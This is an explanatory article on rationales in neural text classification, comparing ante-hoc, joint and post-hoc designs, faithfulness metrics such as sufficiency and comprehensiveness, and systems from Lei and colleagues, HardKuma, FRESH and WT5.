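# Ante-hoc, joint and post-hoc rationales in text classification, and why none guarantees faithfulness

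## What a rationale is and when it is produced

Text classification assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, or labels. Classifiers sort film reviews into positive and negative, news stories by topic, and social media posts into hateful and harmless. The input, usually written x, is a sequence of words, and the output, y, is one of the labels. Neural networks do this well, but they give no readable account of how they got from x to y. In *From outputs to insights*, Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024) name this opacity as an obstacle to using neural networks in medicine, law and humanitarian work.

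A rationale is text given as the reason for a label. A system can produce it before the label (ante-hoc), together with the label (joint) or after the label (post-hoc). Each timing has its own argument for why the stated reason should match the actual decision, but none of these arguments guarantees that it does.

A classifier might label the review "The cast is charming, but the plot is dull and the ending drags" negative. An extractive rationale consists only of words from the input, here perhaps "plot is dull" and "ending drags". Software stores this selection as a mask, a list with a 1 for every selected word and a 0 for every other one. For the thirteen words of this review, the mask is 0000001110011. A free-text rationale, which surveys also call "abstractive", is a new piece of writing, for example "The reviewer likes the actors, but the boring story and slow ending outweigh that."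 This example includes a reasoning step that no highlight can show, that the faults outweigh the praise.

How much the missing step matters depends on the task. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) argue that highlights fall short when a task requires background knowledge. One of their example questions asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". No words in the question explain the right answer, so the annotator had to add that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. For sentiment and topic labels, the evidence is mostly in the text, and most of the datasets that Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) list in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* contain only highlights.

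### Reasons from annotators, then from models

The first rationales came from human annotators. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) worked with 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. They asked annotators to highlight words and phrases that would persuade someone to see the film, or not to see it. Annotators had to mark enough to make a convincing case, but did not have to find every such passage. One of the three researchers annotated 1,800 reviews this way, averaging about 8.5 highlights per review.

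They wanted a more accurate classifier, and the classifier itself gave no reasons. From each training review they made "contrast examples", copies with one highlight deleted. They then trained a support vector machine, which here gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, to score the correct label lower on the copy than on the original. For a positive review x and a copy v, training pushed the weights w toward satisfying w·x − w·v ≥ μ, where μ is a margin chosen in advance. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% without highlights to 92.2% with them, and highlights on only half of the reviews gave 91.7%. For three of the four people in a timing study, marking reasons as well as labels took roughly twice as long as marking labels alone.

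In the same study, deleting all the highlights from the training reviews made the classifier worse, but training on the highlights alone made it worse still, so the annotator's rationales contained much of the useful evidence but far from all of it. Annotators also sometimes used the same words to support opposite labels. One highlighted a passage beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason for a positive label, and another highlighted part of it as a reason for a negative one.

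Annotators disagree in later datasets too. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement on HateXplain, a collection of 20,000 posts with three annotators each, using a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.42 on labels and 0.49 on highlights. On a Portuguese counterpart, it was 0.75 and 0.62. A human rationale is therefore one defensible reading of a text, and a poor choice as the single correct answer for grading a model.

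Models began to produce rationales about a decade after the first annotation work. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced a system that learned to pick words from beer reviews without any human highlights to copy. The rationale had to be short, and it had to suffice, meaning that the selected words alone lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added written explanations for natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators highlighted the decisive words and then wrote an explanation using them, and the researchers trained models to write such explanations too.

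### Three orders of production

Here r is the rationale, f is the component that outputs the label, and g is a component that outputs only the rationale. The setups differ in how r, f and g are connected.

In the ante-hoc setup, a selector g picks the rationale, r = g(x), and a predictor f then assigns the label from it, y = f(r). Here g picks "plot is dull" and "ending drags" from the review, and f receives only those five words. This is meant to ensure that the label rests on the selected words, because the predictor had no others. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) states this in nearly the same terms. Even if this holds, it is a limited guarantee, because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, such a rationale shows what went into the predictor but not how the predictor got from there to "negative".

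In the joint setup, a single model receives the whole review and outputs both the label and the reason, (y, r) = f(x). Producing both in the same computation is meant to let the reason draw on whatever produced the label. In *CLSGen* (2026), for example, one language model feeds a small classification layer and also writes an explanation, and training on both tasks adjusts the parameters they share. Human annotators also fit this pattern, since they give the label and mark the reasons in one sitting.

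In the post-hoc setup, the classifier first labels the full review, y = f(x), and a separate explainer then looks for a rationale for that label, r = g(x, y). For instance, the explainer may delete words one at a time and record how far the probability of "negative" falls. This setup is meant to explain a decision already made by an unmodified classifier. But because the explainer works from outside the classifier, it can only approximate how the classifier reached that decision.

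The literature has no settled names for these arrangements, and some names cover more than one. Camburu and colleagues used "explain-then-predict" for a model that writes an explanation and then derives the label from the explanation alone. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, keeps the name but lets the label depend on both the input x and the explanation r, so that y = f(x, r). Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, used the same arrangement, appending the generated explanation to the question. The ante-hoc promise does not apply to this arrangement, because a model that also receives the full text can reach the label from x without using r.

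| Name | Used by | Setup |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Wiegreffe and colleagues | Ante-hoc |
| Explain-then-predict | Camburu and colleagues | Ante-hoc |
| Explain-then-predict | Sun | Rationale first, but the label also depends on the full input |
| Reasoning | Rajani and colleagues | Rationale first, but the label also depends on the full input |
| Intra-hoc | Herrewijnen and colleagues | Joint |
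| Self-rationalizing | Wiegreffe and colleagues | Joint |
| Predict-then-explain | Sun | Post-hoc |
| Rationalization | Rajani and colleagues | Post-hoc |

The term "joint" causes the most confusion. Lei and colleagues write that they trained their selector and predictor jointly, meaning that the two learned together from one loss (the number that training is meant to reduce). The predictor still received only the selected words, so the system is ante-hoc, and Herrewijnen and colleagues classify it that way. Mendez Guzman and colleagues classify the same system as "multi-task", which suggests one model with two outputs. "End-to-end training" is a less ambiguous name for Lei and colleagues' training method.

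Some systems fit more than one category. In one of the e-SNLI models, a classifier first picks the label. A text generator that shares the classifier's encoding of the input then takes the label as its first word and continues with an explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues count this work as joint, while Sun cites it as an example of predict-then-explain. Both readings are fair, since one network trained with a single loss produces both outputs, but it produces the label first.

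The order of rationale and label also matters within a single language model's output, because it can change the label. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) calls training on the rationale followed by the label "Reason" and the reverse "Explain". It calls the same two orders "CoT" (chain of thought) and "Rationalize" when the model is used. All of these are joint, since one model writes both the rationale and the label with access to the full input. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), models predicted dementia from patients' histories and were scored on the chance of ranking a random patient with the disease above a random one without it. Models that output only a label averaged 0.734. Models that first wrote a free rationale averaged 0.604, and putting the label before the same rationales restored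 performance. The drop probably occurred because the generator of the training rationales already had the correct diagnosis, while the trained model had to write its rationales without one.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

All three promises are about faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

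A rationale can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Suppose the classifier labels the example review negative only because it contains "but", having learned from reviews in which that word usually introduced a complaint. Then "plot is dull" is a plausible but unfaithful rationale, while "but" would be faithful and implausible. Real classifiers do behave this way. Camburu and colleagues cite one that distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy by relying on words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host".

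Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who relies on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also conclude that people should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Agreement with human highlights therefore measures plausibility, though researchers have often treated it as measuring more than that.

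They also propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful at all. An explanation loses information because it simplifies the model's process, so the two will diverge on some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will nearly always find one. A method might be faithful enough to use on film reviews but not on question answering.

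Grading by degree requires a number. The usual ones come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, among them film reviews, fact-checking and e-SNLI. Let p(·) be the probability that the classifier gives to the label it chose for the full text, and let x∖r be the text with the rationale removed. Then

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

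Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 on the full example review, 0.90 on "plot is dull" and "ending drags" alone, and 0.40 on the remaining words, which are mostly about the charming cast. Sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. Both scores are good. Despite its name, sufficiency measures a loss, so lower is better, whereas high comprehensiveness means that the label depended on the removed words. The classifier that relies on "but" might instead give "negative" 0.50 on the same rationale and 0.93 on the remaining words, which still include "but". Sufficiency would then be 0.45 and comprehensiveness 0.02, showing that the rationale doesn't match the words the classifier relies on.

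Comprehensiveness uses the contrast examples of 2007 for testing instead of training. Both formulas use the label the model chose, so they also apply when the model is wrong. Many explainers score every word instead of selecting some, and for these DeYoung and colleagues average the result over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. On film reviews, they compared two ways of scoring words for one classifier: its attention weights, which the network computes when it combines words, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Attention agreed better with the human highlights (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is a perfect ranking), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129, with 0.058 for random scores), which suggests that LIME's rationales were more faithful.

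DeYoung and colleagues offered these scores as a starting point, and they have become the default. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) still divides faithfulness into the same two parts, and Muscato and colleagues describe the benchmark as the common choice for explainable hate speech detection. Sun recommends treating the scores as narrow diagnostic tests, partly because a text with words removed may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

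DeYoung and colleagues did not report faithfulness scores for models that first select words and then classify from those words alone, because they considered such models faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg reject this kind of exemption. They argue that a model claimed to be "inherently interpretable" must pass the same tests as a post-hoc method.

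## Selecting a rationale before classifying (ante-hoc)

The models that DeYoung and colleagues exempted from their faithfulness scores follow a 2016 design by Lei and colleagues. In that design, the selector g is called the generator and the predictor f is called the encoder. Whether such a model is faithful by construction depends on what input each network receives and how the two adapt to each other during training.

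### One loss for two networks

Lei and colleagues trained their system on reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste from 0 to 5 stars. The model predicted a rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so this was regression, but later researchers applied the design to classification by changing the loss. The ratings for any two aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%, so a model could predict the appearance rating well by selecting remarks about smell. To prevent this, the researchers picked out 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect in which the ratings were less correlated.

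During training, the selector, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions, gives every word in a review a probability of selection. For the example review, it might give "dull" 0.9, "drags" 0.8, "charming" 0.3 and "and" 0.05. It then draws a mask at random from these probabilities, say 0000001110011. The predictor receives only "plot is dull" and "ending drags" and outputs its answer. In one version of the selector, each draw also depends on the previous draws, which makes it easier to select whole phrases.

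A single cost scores the result:

cost(z, x, y) = ‖f(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here z is the mask, f(z, x) is the predictor's output for the selected words, and y is the correct answer, so ‖f(z, x) − y‖² is the prediction error. The λ₁ term counts the selected words and penalizes long rationales. The λ₂ term counts the places where the mask switches between 0 and 1 and penalizes scattered rationales. The mask above has five selected words and three switches. A mask that selected "cast", "charming", "plot", "dull" and "drags" would also have five selected words, but nine switches. With λ₂ set to twice λ₁, as in the beer experiments, the penalty is 11λ₁ for the phrases and 23λ₁ for the scattered words.

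The size of λ₁ determines how much a word must improve the prediction to be worth keeping. Lei and colleagues tried values from 0.0002 to 0.0004. At 0.0003, selecting 20 words from a review of average length (145 words) adds 0.006 to the training loss, before any penalty for switching between selected and unselected words. The prediction error is similar in size, at about 0.009 for a network that received the full text.

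Because the mask is random, training minimizes the expected cost over all the masks that the selector might draw:

min over θ_f and θ_g of Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_{z∼g(x)} [cost(z, x, y)]

where θ_f and θ_g are the parameters of the predictor and the selector. The selector learns only from the effect of its choices on the cost.

Lei and colleagues checked the results against about 1,000 reviews in which annotators had marked which sentences discussed which aspect. When the model selected 14% of the text for appearance, 96.3% of the selected words were in sentences about appearance. When it selected 7% of the text, 95.1% were in the right sentences for smell and 80.2% for palate. Selecting a similar share of words by attention weight gave 80.6% for appearance, 88.4% for smell and 65.3% for palate. This is a lenient test of plausibility, because even a word like "the" counts as correct if it is in the right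 sentence.

### Getting a gradient through a yes-or-no choice

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which requires an estimate of how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. A mask of zeros and ones prevents this calculation because it leaves no usable slope. Suppose a small change in the selector raises the probability of selecting "dull" from 0.90 to 0.91. The same random draw will almost always produce the same mask, so the predictor receives the same words and the loss stays the same. In the rare cases where the mask changes, the loss jumps.

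The expected loss does have a slope, because it changes smoothly with the probabilities. But calculating it exactly means trying every mask. The thirteen-word example review has 8,192 masks, and a beer review of average length has more than 10⁴³.

Lei and colleagues estimated the slope from samples, using an approach from reinforcement learning known as REINFORCE. It relies on the fact that the derivative of a probability p equals p times the derivative of log p. Applied to the expected cost, this gives

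∂E[cost] / ∂θ_g = Σ_z cost(z, x, y) · ∂p(z|x)/∂θ_g = E_{z∼g(x)} [cost(z, x, y) · ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ_g]

The right-hand side is an average over masks drawn from the selector, so a few draws can estimate it. The loss enters only as a number, so there is no need to differentiate through the mask. Suppose one draw keeps "plot is dull" and has a loss of 0.1, while another keeps "cast is charming" and has a loss of 2.3. Each update lowers the log-probability of a drawn mask in proportion to its loss, so the second mask is pushed down with 23 times the weight. Because the probabilities of all masks must sum to one, the selector gradually moves toward masks with lower loss.

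The drawback is noise, because only a few masks are sampled from an enormous number, and each gets a single loss for all its words together, which doesn't separate the effect of each word.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, avoided sampling yes-or-no values. Their mask values can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which set the shape of a probability distribution between 0 and 1 (the Kumaraswamy distribution). A random number u, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, then becomes a mask value h in three steps:

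k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = −0.1 + 1.2k

h = min(1, max(0, t))

The middle step stretches the range to (−0.1, 1.1), and the last step sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With a = b = 0.5, for example, u = 0.1 gives t = −0.06 and a mask value of 0, u = 0.5 gives t = 0.575 and the same mask value, and u = 0.9 gives t = 1.08 and a mask value of 1. At these settings, about 16% of draws produce an exact 0 and 21% an exact 1.

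The randomness now comes from u, outside the network. For any given u, the mask value changes smoothly with a and b as long as it lies strictly between 0 and 1, so an ordinary gradient can pass through it. The probability of an exact 0 has a simple formula, so the expected number of selected words, Σᵢ (1 − P(zᵢ = 0)), has an exact gradient whatever value of u is drawn. Bastings and colleagues used this expected number to train the model to select a chosen share of the text. Their λ rises while the model selects more than the target and falls while it selects less, which replaces finding a good λ₁ by trial and error.

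At the same selection rates as in the earlier beer experiments, this "HardKuma" model reached 98.1% precision for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. They also tested it on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film-review sentences with five labels from very negative to very positive. With about 40% of the words, it scored 45.8%, compared with 42.2% for their version of the Lei model and 47.4% for a network given the full text. Most of the words it left out were neutral.

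A mask value of 0.575 means that the predictor receives a weakened version of the word's vector. This can also happen after training, since the model uses a value between 0 and 1 wherever that is the most likely outcome. A word with a mask value of 0 is fully excluded, but other words can be selected to different degrees, which highlighted text does not usually show.

### Selecting everything or nothing

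Even with better gradients, training faces what *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) calls a "chicken and egg" problem. The selector can learn which words matter only from the predictor's errors, while the predictor can learn only from the words the selector passes on. At the start of training, neither the errors nor the selected words are informative, whereas the length penalty gives a clear signal from the first step.

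If the penalty is strong, the selector can avoid it immediately by selecting nothing, and the predictor then gives every review the same answer. Selecting everything gives the most accurate predictions when the penalty is weak. Bastings and colleagues point out that without a penalty, nothing stops the selector from selecting everything, which turns the system into a standard text classifier. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* adds that the learning signal from REINFORCE is so weak that strong penalties often outweigh it.

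In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) ran the Lei model with 20 combinations of λ₁ and λ₂ on each of several datasets. In many cases, its rationales never settled near the desired length, and it selected either the whole document or no words at all. They report the same tendency for HardKuma. Bastings and colleagues had already seen the Lei model select every word when they tried to train it toward a target selection rate. A rationale consisting of the whole review explains nothing, but it is still faithful by construction because the predictor received exactly the text it shows.

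### Training the parts separately

Jain and colleagues' answer was to stop training the two networks together. Their method, FRESH, has three stages, each of which avoids sampling masks during training:

1. A support model learns to classify full texts in the usual way. Its only purpose is to give every word an importance score.
2. An extractor turns the scores into a rationale, by keeping either the k highest-scoring words or the span of k consecutive words with the highest total.
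3. A new classifier, the predictor, learns from the extracted rationales and their labels. It never receives a full text, in training or in use.

The scores can come from any method. Jain and colleagues tried gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, and attention weights from BERT, a pretrained language model. For attention, they used the second-to-last layer's weights from BERT's start marker, whose vector is used for classification, to each word. They set k to the average length of the human rationales, rounded to the nearest 10% of the text, or to 20% for datasets without human rationales.

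If the rationale is limited to 20% of the words, the thirteen-word example review gets a rationale of three words. Suppose the support model scores "dull" 0.25, "drags" 0.20, "charming" 0.14, "but" 0.10, "ending" 0.09, "plot" 0.08, and every other word 0.04 or less. Keeping the top three words yields "charming", "dull" and "drags", while keeping the best three-word span yields "plot is dull". The predictor, trained on thousands of similar fragments, then labels the review from the three selected words.

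The table shows macro F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is averaged over labels. Its maximum is 1. Each entry is the score for the better of the two ways of selecting words, averaged over several training runs. The task in AGNews is to sort short news items by topic. In Evidence Inference, it is to identify what a clinical trial found about a treatment, and in MultiRC, it is to judge whether an answer to a question about a passage is true.

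| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH, attention | FRESH, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (two labels) | 20% | .90 | .74 | .60 | .81 | .70 |
| AGNews | 20% | .94 | .92 | .77 | .91 | .86 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | .73 | .53 | .50 | .68 | .67 |
| Movies | 30% | .95 | .87 | not reported | .94 | .94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | .68 | .64 | .44 | .63 | .67 |

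FRESH comes within .01 of the full-text model on Movies, the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues annotated. But these reviews average 728 words, so a 30% rationale has about 218 words, which is long for an explanation. SST sentences average only 17 words, so a 20% rationale has three or four, and FRESH falls much further behind the full-text model (.81 against .90).

The averages also don't show how much each method's results vary between runs. On SST, runs of the Lei model that kept the top-scoring words ranged from .47 to .84, depending only on the random starting point. The corresponding FRESH runs with attention scores ranged from .80 to .82. The best Lei run beat all of these, so on this dataset, at least, FRESH improved reliability rather than the best achievable result.

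The comparison may also understate how well the older methods work. Their inventors used small recurrent networks, but Jain and colleagues rebuilt both with BERT so that all the systems would use the same underlying model. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, later measured the effect of this change. On beer aroma, the Lei model's agreement with human rationales fell from an F1 of 41.8% with a recurrent network to 32.0% with BERT. They found that BERT's last layers give the words of a sentence very similar vectors, which makes it hard for a selector to tell them apart. When they built the selector from BERT's earlier layers and discarded irrelevant words along the way, agreement rose well above that of previous BERT-based methods. Similarly, *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*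 (2022) kept a recurrent network for HardKuma because BERT gave no improvement, even after tuning. The low figures for Bastings and colleagues in the table come from an untuned version, so their method can probably do better.

Separate training is also useful because human highlights can help train the extractor. Adding them improved FRESH slightly on Evidence Inference and not at all on MultiRC. The Lei model improved considerably with them on Evidence Inference, perhaps because they gave its selector the direct guidance it otherwise lacked.

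### What the guarantee covers

All these systems guarantee that no unselected word reached the predictor directly, which no post-hoc method can guarantee. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) call this "certification of exclusion" in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. If the rationale for the example review is "plot is dull", then "charming", "but" and "drags" were not among the predictor's inputs. The guarantee holds however complicated the predictor is, and even if the importance scores in FRESH are not faithful to the support model.

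The system must remove unselected words before their information spreads to the selected ones. In BERT and similar networks, each layer mixes information between words, so after a few layers the vector for "plot" may also contain information about "charming". If the system masked vectors at that point, the ones it kept could still carry information about unselected words. FRESH avoids this by giving the predictor only the extracted text. Dai and Goebel apply the mask to the initial word vectors, before the predictor combines them.

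Words left out of the rationale cannot affect the label directly, but they can affect it indirectly because the selector reads the whole review. For example, a selector might pick "plot is dull" when the review contains "but" and "cast is charming" when it does not. The word "but" would then affect the label without appearing in a rationale. A word that should play no part in a decision, such as one that reveals a person's gender, could affect the label in the same way. Its absence from the rationale proves that the predictor did not receive it, but the selector may still have used it. The selector can even signal the label to the predictor through its choice of words alone.

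Excluding the other words also does not prove that the predictor used all the selected ones. Given "plot is dull", it may have relied on "dull" alone. Dai and Goebel write that the design guarantees that the selected features are the ones used for the prediction, but it cannot guarantee this. Jain and colleagues are more careful, noting that FRESH cannot shorten a rationale once the extractor has chosen it. Any surplus words therefore stay in, and a fixed rationale length will often include some.

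Jain and colleagues also concede that their method does not readily explain why the extractor selected a particular rationale, and that they do not clearly understand how the predictor uses it. In the example, if the rationale is "charming", "dull" and "drags", it does not show how the predictor weighed one compliment against two complaints. If the rationale is "plot is dull", the support model's scores have already removed the compliment. Much of the weighing may then have happened in the support model, which the guarantee does not cover.

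### Later systems that keep the guarantee

Some systems narrow the first of these gaps by using the same network to select and to predict. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) splits a document into sentences and has one BERT model classify the document from each sentence separately. The sentence with the most confident prediction becomes the rationale, and its prediction becomes the answer. The training loss is an average of the sentences' individual losses, weighted by confidence, which trains the model to be confident about the sentences from which it predicts well. Every step is differentiable, and the choice of rationale is easy to explain because it depends only on the model's confidence. The method guarantees that the answer was predicted from the selected sentence alone, but Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use just part of that sentence.

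On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, this method was almost as accurate as BERT with the full document (90.1% against 90.2%). On film reviews, it reached only 60.6% against BERT's 90.1%, though training with human highlights raised this to 85.8%. Glockner and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on reviews mainly to their containing evidence for both labels. A sentence praising the cast can lead the model to confidently predict "positive" for a review that is negative overall, because no part of the model compares the sentences' content.

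*MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) applies a similar idea to very long texts, the longest with more than 880,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It cuts each text into overlapping excerpts, usually of 256 tokens, and scores each excerpt for every label. In the main version, the highest-scoring excerpt for a label determines that label's score. Only that excerpt affects the result, so the gradient is easy to calculate. The program first scores all the excerpts without storing what it would need for training, then processes the highest-scoring ones again and learns only from those.

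The method beat the best previous results at identifying the political bias of news outlets, assigning trigger warnings to stories, and inferring authors' gender and occupation from their tweets. It did worse than ordinary BERT at labeling EU legal acts (69.2 against 73.1), a task with 4,271 possible labels. With so many labels, the researchers had only enough memory to use excerpts of 64 tokens, which may partly explain the lower score. A 256-token excerpt is short enough for a person to read, but it is a coarse rationale.

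Dai and Goebel train separate selection and prediction networks together, much as in 2016, but use a newer method to handle the gradient problem. For each word, the selector has one score for keeping it and one for dropping it. Training adds random noise to both scores and converts them into shares, such as 0.8 and 0.2. The predictor receives the keep share rounded to 0 or 1, here 1, so it gets either the whole word or nothing. When computing the gradient, the software treats this value as if it had not been rounded. This technique, the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, has become standard for selecting rationales. Dai and Goebel's length penalty is the squared difference between the number of selected words and a target, so it penalizes both empty and complete rationales.

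Their main addition is a teacher, a large model that first learns to select words and predict labels. Smaller models then train to match its selections and labels as well as to predict correctly. On IMDB film reviews with about 10% of the words, the large model reached an accuracy of .912, against .914 with the full text. Training with the teacher raised the accuracy of a small model from .881 to .906 and that of an even smaller one from .863 to .892. Both results exceed what the small models achieved with the full text (.889 and .877), but the full-text versions were trained without a teacher, so this does not show that a selection is better than the whole review.

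Over ten runs, the large model's accuracy had a standard deviation of .004, and it stayed close to the target length. This suggests that instability is no longer a strong objection to end-to-end training, at least for film reviews, although Jain and colleagues used different datasets. Dai and Goebel acknowledge that the two networks can still learn to pass hidden information through the selection. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) addresses that risk by mixing each feature with random values instead of deleting it, but its experiments use tables, images and gene data rather than text.

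### A single model that gives up the guarantee

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (August 2025) removes the separate predictor. One model processes the full text and outputs the label and, for each possible label, a mask with values between 0 and 1. The model learns to classify from unaltered texts, like an ordinary classifier.

The masks learn from two altered copies of each text. If m is the mask for the correct label and b is a meaningless padding vector, then the copies are

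kept copy = m · x + (1 − m) · b

remaining copy = (1 − m) · x + m · b

For the example review, a good mask for "negative" would leave "plot is dull" and "ending drags" nearly intact in the kept copy and fade out the rest. The remaining copy would contain little more than the words about the charming cast. The same model then classifies both copies. Training rewards masks that lead it to give the correct label to the kept copy and a low probability of that label to the remaining one. This training changes only how the model produces masks. The model isn't trained to classify the altered copies, so the masks should adapt to the classifier rather than the reverse. Each word's mask value also depends on its neighbors, which favors the longer passages that human annotators tend to mark.

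On film reviews, the model's classification F1 was .975, compared with .930 for a two-network model in the style of Lei and colleagues. An ordinary classifier scored .965, and the paper attributes the difference between .975 and .965 to chance variation between training runs. The model also scored higher than the two-network model on comprehensiveness, where higher is better (.851 against .210). On 954 scientific abstracts about invasive species, it again had higher classification F1 (.777 against .753) and comprehensiveness (.697 against .367), but it did worse on sufficiency, where lower is better (.088 against −.052).

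Classification improves because the model no longer has to work from fragments. The gain in comprehensiveness calls for more caution, because the masks are trained on almost the same quantities that sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure, so high scores are partly a sign that training succeeded. The two-network model's low comprehensiveness score is also weak evidence against it. A long negative review usually contains more negative remarks than the selector has to pick, and a predictor that is given the leftover ones will still predict "negative". In normal use, however, the predictor never receives those words, so they cannot have directly influenced its label.

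The new model classifies from the full text, so it belongs to the joint setup, and a mask value of 0 no longer guarantees that a word had no effect on the label. The evidence that a word had no effect comes from tests on altered texts, as it would for a post-hoc explanation.

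## Producing label and rationale together (joint)

The argument for trusting a joint model's rationale is that one network produces both the rationale and the label. The strength of this argument depends on what the network learns, and most joint systems learn to reproduce rationales that people wrote or marked.

### Two datasets of written explanations

Much of the evidence on written rationales comes from two datasets, e-SNLI and CoS-E. The first extends SNLI, a natural language inference dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, each with a "premise" and a "hypothesis". Camburu and colleagues showed crowd workers each pair with its label and asked why the label was right. One premise describes a woman standing behind a child in a swing, and its hypothesis is about a young mother playing with her daughter. A worker explained the label "neutral" by writing, "Child does not imply daughter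 and woman does not imply mother."

Workers had to use at least half of their highlighted words in the explanation and add others, because a good explanation connects the highlighted words. The researchers had 11% of the explanations rewritten because these followed uninformative templates, such as "[premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". From a sample of 1,000, they estimated the remaining error rate at 9.6%. The rate was about twice as high for entailment, where workers often gave only part of the reason.

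CoS-E covers multiple-choice commonsense questions, including the hamburger question. Rajani and colleagues showed workers the question, the choices and the correct answer, and asked them to highlight words in the question and write a short explanation. Version 1.0 has 7,610 training questions with three choices each, and version 1.11 has 9,741 with five. Only one worker explained each question, and the quality is uneven. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) describe a question about filling something with ink, where the explanation for the answer "printer" was "health complications". A majority of their raters agreed that the explanation supported the answer in 16 of 100 CoS-E examples, compared with 78 of 100 for e-SNLI. Wiegreffe and colleagues found this noise in version 1.11 but not in version 1.0.

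In both datasets, workers justified a label they had been given. Their explanations are arguments for the correct answer, and a joint model trained on them learns to write such arguments.

### Writing both in one output

The joint model of Camburu and colleagues uses a recurrent network to turn the premise into a vector u and the hypothesis into a vector v. It then combines them into

f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v]

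where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The classifier and the text generator both read f. The generator starts from the label, which is the correct one during training and the classifier's choice in use.

The training loss combines the two tasks:

L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

Each part is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the human answer. The explanation part sums this over every word, so it is much larger. A weight α between 0 and 1 balances the two, and 0.6 gave the best label accuracy.

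Learning to write explanations barely lowered the model's label accuracy, from 84.01% of test pairs for the same classifier without explanations to 83.96%. The explanations were much worse than the labels. The researchers graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs, leaving out the 20 with wrong labels, and scored only 34.68% as correct. This may be partly because they had chosen the model's settings for label accuracy alone. A separate model that wrote the explanation first, and could also attend to individual words in the two sentences, reached 64.27% correct explanations, with a label accuracy of 81.71%.

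WT5, by Narang and colleagues, generates the label and the rationale as one text, so it needs no separate classifier. It builds on T5, a pretrained model that handles every task by turning one text into another. To classify a review, the model is given the word "explain", the name of the task and the review, and the target output is something like "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". For extractive rationales, the model writes out the highlighted passages one after another, and a program then finds them in the review.

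The loss is the ordinary one for predicting the next token, but it splits into the same two parts. If y is the label and r₁, r₂, … are the tokens of the rationale, then

−log p(y, r | x) = −log p(y | x) − Σₜ log p(rₜ | x, y, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

The label comes first, so its probability depends only on the input. The rationale depends on both the input and the label, which lets the model tailor the rationale to the label.

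The table compares the largest WT5 model (11 billion parameters) with the best earlier systems. Label scores are accuracies, except for MultiRC, where they are F1 scores. The last two columns give the percentage of rationales that a majority of five raters judged to support the label.

| Dataset | Label score, earlier best | Label score, WT5 | Human rationales accepted | WT5 rationales accepted |
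|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.6 | 92.3 | 78 | 90 |
| CoS-E (1.11) | 83.7 | 82.7 | 16 | 30 |
| Movies | 92.2 | 99.0 | 99 | 94 |
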